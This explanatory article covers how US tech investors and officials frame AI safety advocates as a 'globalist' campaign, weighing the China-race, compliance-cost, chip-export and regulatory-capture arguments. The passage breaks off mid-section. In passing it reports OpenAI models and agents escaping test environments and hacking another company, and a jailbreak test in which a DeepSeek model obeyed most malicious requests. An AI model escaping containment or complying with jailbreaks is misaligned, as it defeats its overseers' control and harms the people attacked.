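# The framing of AI safety advocates as a globalist campaign to slow American innovation, and how it spread among tech investors

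## AI safety advocates, their critics and the word "globalist"

Since 2023, a number of American technology investors have described people who warn about catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence as an organized movement with rich donors that would slow American companies and put the technology under international control. Officials in the second Trump administration began using this description in 2025. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that President Donald Trump used the words "globalist scheme" at the United Nations in September 2026 to describe plans for international oversight of AI.

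The "globalist" framing is aimed at AI safety advocates, the people and groups that publicly argue for measures against severe harm from advanced AI. Their opponents often call them "doomers", a mostly hostile label for anyone who thinks AI may cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The two terms do not cover quite the same people, because an advocate can think extinction is unlikely and still want safety laws.

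### What the advocates ask for

Some advocates are researchers, such as Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI. Others work at nonprofits like the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute, and a few large donors fund much of that nonprofit work. Still others work at the companies that build AI. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, published an essay on September 12, 2026 that asked developers to improve their models more slowly and to give independent evaluators complete access. Roytburg notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly backed the call, while Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, called the fears overblown.

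Their demands run from paperwork to prohibition. In the table, a frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI models.

| Demand | What it would require | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plans | Frontier developers state publicly how they test for severe dangers and what they will do if they find them | A state or national legislature |
| Independent testing | Outside evaluators examine powerful models | The companies by choice, or a legislature |
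| Liability | Developers pay for severe harm that their models cause | Courts and legislatures |
| Export controls | Washington restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China and other rivals | The US government alone |
| Coordinated slowdown | Several companies or countries agree to reduce the pace of development | The companies, or governments if the deal is to bind rivals abroad |
| Ban on superintelligence | Nobody builds AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks | Every government with the computing power to build it |

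Only the ban clearly needs a treaty. The California legislature or Congress can require safety plans, testing and liability without consulting other countries. Export controls are nearly the opposite of world government, because one nation uses them to hold back another.

Supporters of these measures also disagree with one another. Anthropic trains frontier models on the theory that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, safety-minded developers should be among the leaders. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejects that theory. His 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls for an international halt to such work, including Anthropic's. Amodei has argued for tighter chip controls to keep democracies ahead of China, whereas a global ban would need China's agreement. Supporters also split over liability in 2024, when the political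 arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have let the state sue developers over catastrophic harm. OpenAI opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for major changes, got some of them, and then said only that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

When a critic says that AI safety advocates want something, the claim is usually true of some of them. For example, before the UN session, the heads of over 20 governments, most of them in Europe, called for safety rules that developers of advanced AI would have to follow. According to Roytburg, the United States and China both withheld their support.

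### Effective altruism

Much of the suspicion falls on effective altruism, or EA, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to wherever they do the most good. It took shape around 2010, largely among philosophers at Oxford, and at first it favored cheap, well-tested charity such as malaria nets. Part of the movement then reasoned that far more people may live in the future than are alive now, so even a small reduction in the risk of human extinction could outweigh almost any other good deed. They came to rank AI near the top of their list of extinction risks.

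EA's main funder of AI safety work is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It also spends heavily on global health and other causes unrelated to AI. Another EA donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, did the movement lasting harm when his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in 2022 amid a vast fraud.

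Effective altruism (EA) has critics on both the American right and left. On the right, Carroll (2026), in *Effective altruism*, calls it the "atheist religion of the global tech elite" and describes a wealthy movement that now seeks influence over AI. On the left, Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argues that Silicon Valley's rich embraced the philosophy because it gave them an excuse to hoard wealth. Gyauch-Lewis also traces the movement's 2026 feud with the White House to a Defense Department post that read "Americanism, not Effective Altruism".

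Effective altruism and AI safety overlap but are not the same. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, became worried through AI research. The governments that asked for binding rules at the UN are not effective altruists either. How much the overlap matters depends on what the movement's grants fund rather than on its philosophy.

### The critics and the posts they held

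Five critics recur in the story.

- David Sacks is a venture capitalist and a co-host of the technology podcast "All-In"; he was the White House "AI and crypto czar" from January 2025 to March 2026 and co-chairs the president's science council.
- Marc Andreessen co-founded the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and has sat on the science council since March 2026.
- Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded PayPal and the data company Palantir, served on Trump's transition team in 2016 and has held no post in the second administration; he was once a donor to Yudkowsky's institute.
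- Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at Andreessen's firm, advised the White House on AI policy from early 2025 and announced in June 2026 that he would leave at the end of the month.
- Michael Kratsios, a former chief of staff at Thiel's investment firm, has headed the White House science office since March 2025 and co-chairs the science council with Sacks.

Sacks's changing role causes most of the confusion. Trump picked him as AI and crypto czar in December 2024, after a campaign in which Sacks had raised money among technology donors and held an event at his San Francisco home (Fortune, 2024). The czar was a special government employee, who may serve only a limited number of days. Newser's *White House AI, Crypto Czar Says His Time Is Up* (2026) reports that Sacks gave up the title in late March 2026 because he had used up his 130 days. He kept his seat as co-chair of the President's Council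 of Advisors on Science and Technology, which the czar had held from the start, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). The council advises but cannot make rules, though Sacks's influence did not depend on the title. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) describes him in September 2026 as an outside adviser with direct access to the president. A statement he made that month is therefore a presidential adviser's opinion, whereas one from 2025 came from the official in charge of AI policy.

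The council's membership shows how close the investors now are to the government. Taylor (2026), in *White House Announces PCAST Members*, counted one university scientist among the first 13 members. The council in Trump's first term had eight university scientists among its 15 members. Nearly all the new members are current or former chief executives of technology companies, and the list includes Andreessen, Huang, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and David Friedberg, another "All-In" host.

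Krishnan's job was less visible and more hands-on. Constantin (2026) writes in *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* that he shaped the administration's AI action plan and left to start an AI policy institution outside government. In *Senior AI Advisor to Leave Trump Administration*, Brady (2026) recalls that Krishnan's support for skilled immigration caused a dispute that angered part of Trump's base when he arrived. In *Trump announces an AI czar for his newly created 'Super Intelligence Force'*, Chen (2026) reported the appointment of a new AI czar on October 4, 2026.

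These five do not represent all technology investors. In late 2023 General Catalyst and other venture firms backed voluntary AI guidelines, drawn up with comments from the US Commerce Department. Andreessen publicly responded "Absolutely not," as quoted in Axios' *Why Silicon Valley doesn't agree on AI's future*. The article also describes "effective accelerationism", a counter-movement to EA whose followers want AI developed as fast as possible and call the other camp Luddites. It cautions that venture capitalists on both sides are also advertising their firms to founders.

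### The word "globalist"

The vocabulary is much older than the dispute over AI. In 1943 Clare Boothe Luce, a Republican congresswoman, mocked Vice President Henry Wallace's plans for the postwar world as "globaloney", and some American conservatives have distrusted international bodies ever since. Bunk's *The Origins of the 'Globalist' Slur* traces the insult's antisemitic roots to the 1940s, and AlterNet (2018), a left-wing outlet, says globalism has been a far-right conspiracy theory for most of a century.

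The two usages have been hard to distinguish. When Pat Buchanan challenged President George H. W. Bush for the Republican nomination in December 1991, he said, "He is a globalist and we are nationalists." Bush was an Episcopalian from New England, and Buchanan was objecting to his positions on trade and foreign commitments. Yet that same month the influential conservative editor William F. Buckley wrote that he could not defend Buchanan against the charge of antisemitism.

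Trump brought the word into the mainstream. "Americanism, not globalism, will be our credo," he told the Republican convention in 2016. The Defense Department's post about effective altruism copies that line almost exactly. When his economic adviser Gary Cohn, who is Jewish, resigned in March 2018, Trump said, "He may be a globalist, but I still like him," as The Jerusalem Post's *Trump attacks Koch brothers with antisemitic dog whistle* records. Later that year he applied the word to the Koch brothers, conservative donors who are not Jewish. In October 2020 he told a Florida rally that "radical globalists" and wealthy donors owned Joe Biden. *Trump's New Antisemitic Talking Point* (2020), from the advocacy site How to Fight Antisemitism, counted nine such remarks by October 20. Social Europe's *Donald Trump Is a Globalist* (April 2025) called "globalist" his preferred epithet.

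The charge of antisemitism rests on the word's history and on the story that usually accompanies it, in which rich people without loyalty to any country secretly direct events. Jonathan Greenblatt, who heads the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a Jewish civil rights group, told reporters in 2018 that the term began as a reference to Jews with allegiance to "some global conspiracy". According to an article in the record of a House hearing (U.S. Congress, 2024), the person most often cast as the globalist enemy is George Soros, a Jewish financier and Holocaust survivor. *Six Antisemitic Tropes Conspiracy Theorists Use to Demonize Jews* (Wolfson, 2026), a guide published eight days after Trump's UN speech, begins by discussing winking references to "globalists".

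Those who use the word reply that they mean it literally, as a term for people who would give international institutions authority over their own country. Trump offered this definition at a Houston rally in October 2018, saying that a globalist "wants the globe to do well, frankly, not caring about our country so much". The dictionary definition supports an innocent reading, and even AJC's *Globalist*, an entry in the American Jewish Committee's glossary of antisemitic terms, opens with a neutral definition about economic and foreign policy. The ADL acknowledges on its website that the term is "not inherently antisemitic". The article in the House record also acknowledges that some politicians may not know the word's overtones.

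The reply is persuasive for the UN speech, because Trump was addressing an international institution about proposals for international oversight, and listeners could follow him without treating "globalist" as code. Clark (2026), in *Trump*, written for the conservative site RedState, also uses the word plainly, to describe who controls the technology. The 2020 remarks about Biden are harder to defend, since they mention no institution, only unnamed rich people who own a politician. Both patterns appear in talk about AI safety. A claim that a specific foundation paid a specific group to lobby for a specific bill is ordinary political criticism that records can settle, but a claim that hidden money is behind the whole alarm has the same form as the older story, whatever the speaker intends.

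### The frame and its four claims

The political scientist Robert Entman gave the standard account of framing in a 1993 article. He wrote that framing an issue means selecting some aspects of reality and making them more prominent to promote a definition of the problem, an explanation of its cause, a moral judgment and a remedy. A text can frame an issue without including all four, and hardly any critic of AI safety includes them all.

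In this framing, the problem is that America could lose the AI race, and the cause is an alarm that somebody has staged. In a June 2026 interview, Sacks put the country's lead over China at six to nine months and said the country could lose it through overregulation (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). After Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, Sacks suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

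Critics differ in how harshly they judge the advocates. Those who call them "globalist" accuse them of disloyalty. Sacks accuses them of little more than overreacting when he says, in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, "I think this is becoming a panic". Sacks would leave safety to the developers and remove regulatory barriers, and Trump would refuse international oversight. Trump also wanted an "AI Force" to fight "doomers", as Curi (2026) reported in *Trump wants an "AI Force" to fight "doomers"* the day before the UN speech.

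Entman added that a frame works as much by what it leaves out. This one has little room for the advocates who want export controls, or for events such as OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company. But a frame is not a falsehood. The advocates have one too, in which reckless competition between companies is the cause and restraint is the cure. Whether the critics' version is accurate depends on four claims of fact:

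- Caution in the United States would hand the lead in AI to China.
- Safety rules serve the interests of large AI companies, which can afford to comply when smaller rivals cannot.
- Wealthy donors manufacture the public's fear of AI.
- AI safety policy leads to world government.

These are separate claims about different people. If executives exaggerate the danger to keep out competitors, their motive is profit. Donors who pay nonprofits to spread the alarm may fully believe the warnings. Proving one claim would not settle whether the other is true, and neither would show that anyone wants a world government.

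## The claim that caution would hand the lead to China

This claim has support well beyond the people who talk about globalists. Those who make it need not show that AI safety advocates are disloyal or dishonest, because the argument is about effects:

1. The country that leads in AI will have decisive economic and military power.
2. China will not slow down.
3. Safety rules slow American companies appreciably.
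4. So people who campaign for such rules help China, whatever they intend.

The conclusion also follows only if the delay is large compared with America's lead, an assumption speakers usually leave out. A one-week delay would hardly matter to a country six months ahead.

### Who makes the argument

Keegan McBride, a lecturer at the Oxford Internet Institute, made an early version of this claim in a 2024 essay for The National Interest, *The Threat of “AI Safety” to American AI Leadership*. McBride wrote that a "small, influential, and well-financed lobbying effort" was behind President Biden's executive order on AI and the new AI safety institutes in the United States and Britain. McBride argued that the lobby had already slowed AI down and that, by stifling American developers, it gave adversaries an opening to catch up or pull ahead. The essay gives no figure for the delay.

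Vice President JD Vance made the argument at the Paris AI summit on February 11, 2025. He told an audience that included heads of government that nobody would win the future of AI through "hand-wringing about safety". Most of his complaints about excessive regulation concerned European laws. He also cautioned other countries against deals with authoritarian states that export subsidized technology, evidently referring to China. The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's declaration.

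David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, applied the argument to American states at Davos in January 2026. If the states had 1,200 different AI laws, he said, "I worry that we could lose the AI race." *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'* (Bove, 2026) reports that Sacks feared a "fit of pessimism" and cited a Stanford survey in which 83 percent of Chinese respondents, but only 39 percent of Americans, saw AI as more beneficial than harmful. State legislators introduced about 1,200 AI bills in 2025. They enacted about 100, by the National Conference of State Legislatures' count, and most of those dealt with matters such as deepfakes rather than catastrophic risk.

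James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, makes the general case against precaution. His 2023 book *The Conservative Futurist* blames part of America's slow growth since the early 1970s on regulation and on a culture that came to fear new technology. His *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement* (2026) traces calls for a permanent ban on superintelligence to the same aversion to risk and disruption. Adam Thierer made the legal version of the complaint in *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (Technology Liberation Front, 2022). He argued that regulators who follow the precautionary principle treat an innovation as "guilty until proven innocent", and that although they see the accidents they prevent, nobody sees the cures and products that never arrive.

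The example of China makes the downside of caution easier to picture. In *Yes, deep concern about China should influence AI policy in Washington*, Pethokoukis (2026) asks readers to imagine that a Chinese company had released the first powerful chatbot in late 2022, with American efforts a year or two behind. AI safety advocates reply that learning by trial and error works only when a society can survive the errors. That reply doesn't address whether caution would give China the lead, so each premise of that claim needs to be tested separately.

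### Whether AI decides national power

Politicians of both parties accept this premise. In September 2026, Trump said, "Whoever wins AI, wins" (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). *Let's compete with China on AI social impact* (Elgan, 2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that "nothing else matters" if China pulls ahead, and cites Democratic Senator Chris Coons as saying that American prosperity and safety depend on winning.

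The premise is most plausible if AI can improve itself. In *The AI danger that matters most?*, Thiessen (2026) argues that the United States could answer a Soviet lead in missiles during the Cold War by building more missiles, but that a country that falls behind in AI might never catch up, because better AI helps build the next AI. Thiessen takes this point from Chris Brose, the president of Anduril, a defense company with an obvious interest in the conclusion.

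Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) gives a more concrete example. The company's Mythos Preview model, which it gave to selected partners in April 2026, can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help. If a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Communist Party could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone had patched the vulnerabilities. A short lead can therefore give a real advantage. But Anthropic also warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, and it expects a continuing contest in which adoption and worldwide sales matter too.

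Others doubt that such leads bring dominance. Scott Alexander, a blogger sympathetic to AI safety, asks in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* who "won" electricity. Thomas Edison got rich, but the balance of power did not change, and every developed country now has electricity. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how a marginal advantage in one model would become military domination when manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics also matter.

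A few months' delay in American AI development would do little harm if AI turns out to resemble electricity, but it could be ruinous if AI improves itself so fast that a few months decide everything. People are also most likely to lose control of AI in that second case. It is inconsistent to cite rapid self-improvement as the reason China must not get ahead and then dismiss it as hype when safety advocates cite it.

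### Whether China would slow down

Beijing may refuse to slow down, since it has spent tens of billions of dollars on AI and chips and did not back the European-led call for binding safety measures. But China's pace also depends on America's, because Chinese companies train models on the outputs of stronger, usually American ones, a practice called "distillation". Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to distill and worse methods to steal. Hyams (2026), who sits on the board of a super PAC that supports AI safeguards, makes the same point in *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism*.

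If China relies on copying American models, it cannot easily overtake the United States, but it can catch up while the United States waits. That dependence would protect the United States from falling behind China, but it would not preserve the size of the American lead.

Chinese developers may also have different goals from American ones. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes their different priorities to industry constraints and Beijing's policy. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* goes further and suggests that the American account of the race may rest on misconceptions about what China is trying to do. On this view, China plans to stay a year or two behind in models and win by putting them into factories, robots and weapons. The essayist Rohit Krishnan (not Sriram Krishnan, the former White House adviser) thinks relying on this is risky.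 He points out in Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* that the head of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese lab, believes in superintelligence, and that the Communist Party can redirect capital very quickly once it sees a strategic opening.

China also regulates AI, in some respects more strictly than the United States does. Since 2023 companies there have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering many public chatbots. Hyams also cites rules to protect children and a court decision that companies may not replace workers with AI. He notes that in September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, argued that AI threatens party rule and called for still more control. In November *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, published an essay, "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?", which warned that frontier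 models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival.

These signs suggest that Chinese officials might discuss limits, not that China has accepted any. Much Chinese regulation controls what chatbots may say, and a government can censor chatbots without slowing their development. According to *2028*, only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and none had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. The paper also cites a US government test of a common jailbreaking technique, a way of tricking a model past its safeguards, in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models.

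### The size of the American lead

How long the United States can delay without losing its lead depends on how far ahead it is. Most estimates of that lead come from people with a stake in the answer. Anthropic, for example, competes with Chinese labs and wants tighter controls on chip sales to them. It told a House committee that DeepSeek's R1 model had temporarily narrowed the lead (Anthropic, 2025). *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), published by the research group Forethought, compares the two countries' computing power, or "compute".

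| What is compared | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Models, January 2025 | Lead falls from 18 months to 6 after R1 | Anthropic |
| Models, May 2026 | At least several months | Anthropic |
| Models, June 2026 | 6 to 9 months | Sacks |
| Models, November 2026 | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months | Amodei |
| Chip production, 2026 | Huawei makes 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, falling to 2% in 2027 | An analysis cited by Anthropic |
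| Ownership of AI compute | Chinese companies own about 5% of the world total | Epoch AI, cited by Hyams |
| Total AI compute, October 2026 | About 9 to 1 in America's favor | Parrack |

Sacks and Amodei disagree about much else, but their estimates of America's lead over China in AI models overlap. The lead is short, and DeepSeek's R1 showed that one good release can shrink it. America's lead in chips is much larger. Chinese models are closer to American ones than the gap in chips would suggest, partly because Chinese labs distill American models and get American chips through smuggling and loopholes in export controls.

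Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, but that this makes its research only about 1.9 times as fast, because experiments do not run perfectly in parallel. This is roughly the gain expected if research speed grew with the square root of compute. Parrack concludes that the United States could give up some of its lead in models and still keep pace with China using a fraction of its chips. This could go wrong, Parrack adds, if China pooled its compute while American companies kept theirs separate, for example, or if export controls failed.

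### What safety rules cost

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published in Astral Codex Ten in late 2025, Alexander estimated the cost of laws like California's SB 53, which makes large developers publish safety plans and report on severe dangers. Alexander put the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test models, at $5 million and $15 million. The essay allows $25 million for a company to do the same work, which is 0.1 percent of $25 billion, a low guess at the cost of training OpenAI's next major model. People at AI labs told Alexander that staff time, complexity and delay would raise the figure about tenfold, to 1 percent, and Alexander added another 1 percent for outside audits and chip tracking that advocates might demand later. If the United States can train a model ten times the size of China's best, a 2 percent surcharge would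 reduce that to about 9.8 times.

In reply, Krishnan accepts most of these figures but rejects the conclusion. About 2,000 of Facebook's 80,000 employees, or 2.5 percent, work in its legal department, but Krishnan thinks the strain the department puts on the business far exceeds 2.5 percent. Compliance work slows every team that has to wait for it and may deter young researchers whom labs want to hire. Regulation also tends to grow, as it did in finance after 2008. Alexander answered in a comment on Strange Loop Canon that the 1 percent figure already covers this kind of friction.

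Neither has a measurement. Alexander relies on the impressions of unnamed lab employees, and Krishnan relies on an analogy with a social media company. Even if the surcharge were 20 percent instead of Alexander's 2, America's tenfold advantage would fall only to about 8.3-fold. Krishnan's concern about speed is harder to answer. If compliance made research 10 percent slower, the United States would lose about five weeks of its lead in models every year.

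California's law took effect in January 2026, and any slowdown from it has been hard to see. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer. Progress might have been faster still without the law, but no one has found evidence that the law slowed it "appreciably."

Alexander and Krishnan agree that other kinds of AI law could do more damage. Colorado's 2024 AI act, as passed, required schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI systems for important decisions to assess those systems for discrimination every year. That burden falls on thousands of small users and could slow adoption, the area where Alexander thinks China hopes to win. The act's purpose was fairness, and AI safety advocates in the sense used here had little to do with it. Sacks's figure of 1,200 laws includes both AI safety laws and laws like Colorado's.

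### Anthropic's six-week delay

A deliberate slowdown should burden AI companies more than reporting rules, which are among the lightest measures advocates want. Anthropic provided a test case on November 30, 2026, when Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft, and said that no incident had prompted the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as calling the delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

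The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favors a much longer slowdown, used its model of AI progress to estimate the effect of the delay. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland considers a slight underestimate. The effect is small because research continues while the big training run is on hold.

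Sacks estimated the lead at six to nine months, or about 180 to 270 days. If the delay had shortened that lead by the full 42 days, Anthropic would have given up 16 to 23 percent of it. A loss of three days would be less than 2 percent. A pause in one stage of development does not necessarily delay AI capabilities by the same amount.

Anthropic's delay is much weaker evidence about the effects of rules that bind every company. Anthropic delayed once, on its own, while OpenAI and Google could carry on, so it may have lost ground to them without the United States losing any to China. A law would apply to every new model, so American rivals could not make up for one company's delay. It might also restrict research, which Anthropic's delay mostly did not affect.

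The same forecasting model gives some idea of the difference. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Lifland estimated the effect of such waits if they applied throughout the coming acceleration. Gould and Bostock (2026) made a similar estimate for superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

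| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

A repeated wait can delay progress by more than its own length because each generation of AI helps build the next. If China kept to its own schedule, a delay of 126 days would use up between 47 and 70 percent of the lead that Sacks described. The estimates come from a speculative model with wide margins of error, and they ignore the effect on Chinese labs that copy American ones. Even so, a delay of that size is appreciable.

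The third premise therefore looks weak when applied to safety plans and testing, but strong when applied to a long slowdown by the United States alone. Many advocates agree about the unilateral slowdown. Lifland thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary, because making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and the American lead is "nowhere near that long". *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, says that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked Washington to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI, and did not ask it to slow American companies first.

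### The dispute over chip exports

Many safety advocates support export controls on China, which also complicates the claim that they help it. Chhabra (2025), who leads national security policy at Anthropic, told senators that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap in AI. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* opposed sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market.

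Some of the advocates' critics have opposed export controls on AI chips. Alexander quotes a *New York Times* report that Sacks disliked a Biden administration rule on worldwide chip sales and questioned Washington's consensus against selling AI chips abroad. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its more powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25 percent.

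Chip smuggling and sales to China would affect the American lead in compute far more than the safety laws would. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, for the compute that each country would add in 2026. Without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much as China. Smuggling at the usual rate would cut the ratio to about 10, and allowing Nvidia to sell China one of its best chips would cut it to about 2. A change from 10 to 9.8 is negligible by comparison.

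Sacks and Nvidia's Jensen Huang have a case for selling American chips to China. Chinese developers who build on those chips stay dependent on them, whereas a ban gives Huawei a protected home market and the revenue to improve its own. Anthropic answers that Beijing was investing heavily in its chip industry years before the export controls and will continue with or without them. Both companies have a commercial interest in their positions, since Nvidia earns money from the sales and Anthropic competes with the buyers.

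This undermines the charge that safety advocates as a group help China, but it doesn't refute the original argument, because a person can want tight chip controls and no safety rules, as plenty of China hawks do. Alexander mentions a *Washington Examiner* article that credited effective altruists with some of the strongest bills to protect America's lead. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, which is hostile to the chip controls, traces them partly to compute governance, the idea of controlling AI through the chips it needs, which many AI safety advocates promote. The advocates therefore deserve some of the credit if the controls hold China back.

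### Racing as a source of risk

Advocates also dispute that going faster is the safe choice. *2028* warns that in a close race, companies would release models without prudent testing and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic draws a hawkish conclusion from this. It wants the United States to lead by 12 to 24 months, partly so that the country has time to be careful and can bargain with China from a position of strength.

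Rushing can also slow a lab down. Parrack notes that OpenAI lost weeks to months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release after its agents escaped from test environments. A steadier pace might have been no slower overall. A lead is also worth little if China can steal the model, and Parrack argues that American labs need time to defend themselves against a foreign state.

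These points weaken the case for maximum speed, but they do not show that the US could adopt any amount of caution without risking its lead. In *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (AEI, 2026), Hal Brands, a foreign policy scholar at AEI, thinks the US can do both, but adds that Washington must get serious about securing restraint from China in return.

### Whether anyone could check China's promises

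The critics' best answer to proposals for mutual restraint is that nobody could verify it. Inspectors can count missile silos, but AI training runs happen inside ordinary-looking data centers, and a better algorithm may leave no physical trace. China could sign an agreement and continue in secret while American companies, watched by courts and a free press, slowed down. An earlier promise offers a discouraging precedent. In September 2015, Xi Jinping told President Obama that China would not steal trade secrets by hacking, and by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its word.

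In *America couldn’t govern AI if it wanted to*, Laffin (2026) doubts that America could regulate AI even at home and says the realistic path is to beat China and "pray that catastrophes are small". Most advocates of pacing acknowledge the problem but reject that remedy. Amodei's September essay calls for coordination with authoritarian governments only "to the extent this is possible". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. *Pacing the Frontier* concedes that the tools for pacing the whole frontier do not yet exist.

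The largest training runs look much easier to detect than small experiments and new algorithms, because they need huge numbers of scarce chips and a great deal of electricity, which are hard to hide completely. Chips that report their location would help to expose both smuggling and secret data centers. In August 2026 IFP recommended that Washington use its existing AI talks with China to prepare verification measures, before either side has promised anything. Until such measures work, the objection is a strong argument against trusting China to join a slowdown. It doesn't apply to a law that makes American companies publish their safety plans, because such a law doesn't depend on China doing anything.

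## The claim that safety rules serve large AI companies

Sacks, Andreessen and other investors also say that AI companies have a selfish reason to talk about danger. They argue that frightened legislators pass complicated rules, which large companies can afford to follow but smaller rivals cannot. They are alleging regulatory capture, in which an industry or company shapes regulation to serve its own interests. Motives are hard to prove, but the laws show who has to do what, and lobbying records show which companies wanted them.

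### The theory of regulatory capture

George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation and benefits from it. He was disputing the assumption that governments regulate industries mainly to protect the public. The favor an industry most wants is often control over who may enter the business, because established firms would have to share a cash subsidy with every newcomer. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not let any new trunk airline start since its creation in 1938. The federal insurer of bank deposits had cut the entry of new banks by 60 percent.

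Stigler's article became the classic statement of regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used that phrase in it. A retrospective in ProMarket says that he overclaimed, and gives his "as a rule" sentence as the main example. Stigler also noticed that politics can favor small firms. When the federal government allocated oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries got 11.4 percent of their daily needs and the largest got 3.8 percent.

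Bruce Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), explained how such rules win public support. While reviewing proposed regulations for the federal government in the 1970s, he was surprised to find that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules and sometimes feared losing them. He illustrated this with laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws because they object to drinking, which gives the laws a respectable public justification. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because they make more money when their legal competitors are closed.

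Yandle's theory explains who supports a rule, but it isn't a test of whether the rule is good, since Sunday closing laws could reduce drunkenness and enrich bootleggers at the same time.

### Andreessen's version for AI

Marc Andreessen's *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), published in June, applied the theory to AI. He wrote that the Baptists sincerely believe AI threatens humanity, while the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a cartel of government-approved AI vendors, protected from start-ups and open-source competitors. He cited the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 as a precedent. Reformers wanted it as a check on banks that were "too big to fail", but he wrote that those banks then grew much larger. A month later he said on a podcast that big companies wanted a "government-protected cartel" in which an AI business would need "fleets of lawyers",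 as Fortune (2023) reported.

Three weeks before the essay appeared, Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate committee that a new federal agency should license the most capable AI models. Licensing is the kind of entry control that Stigler described, but Altman also asked the senators not to hold back smaller companies and open-source projects.

Andreessen writes that the bootleggers exploit the Baptists "even when the Baptists are right", a concession that people who repeat his argument tend to drop. So even if Anthropic or OpenAI profits from regulation, that doesn't show that AI is safe. Andreessen argues separately that it is safe because software has no goals of its own. He also has a stake, since his firm invests in AI start-ups that do better with fewer rules. Alan Jacobs, a humanities professor who published an annotated copy of the essay, complained that Andreessen questions everyone's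 motives except his own.

### The quarrel of October 2025

The White House and Anthropic began fighting publicly over the theory after a speech by Jack Clark, one of the company's co-founders. Clark (2025) published the text in his newsletter on October 13 as *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*. He compared humanity to a child who is afraid of shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds that the shapes are real creatures. He wrote that he was "deeply afraid", partly because AI systems had begun to help design their successors.

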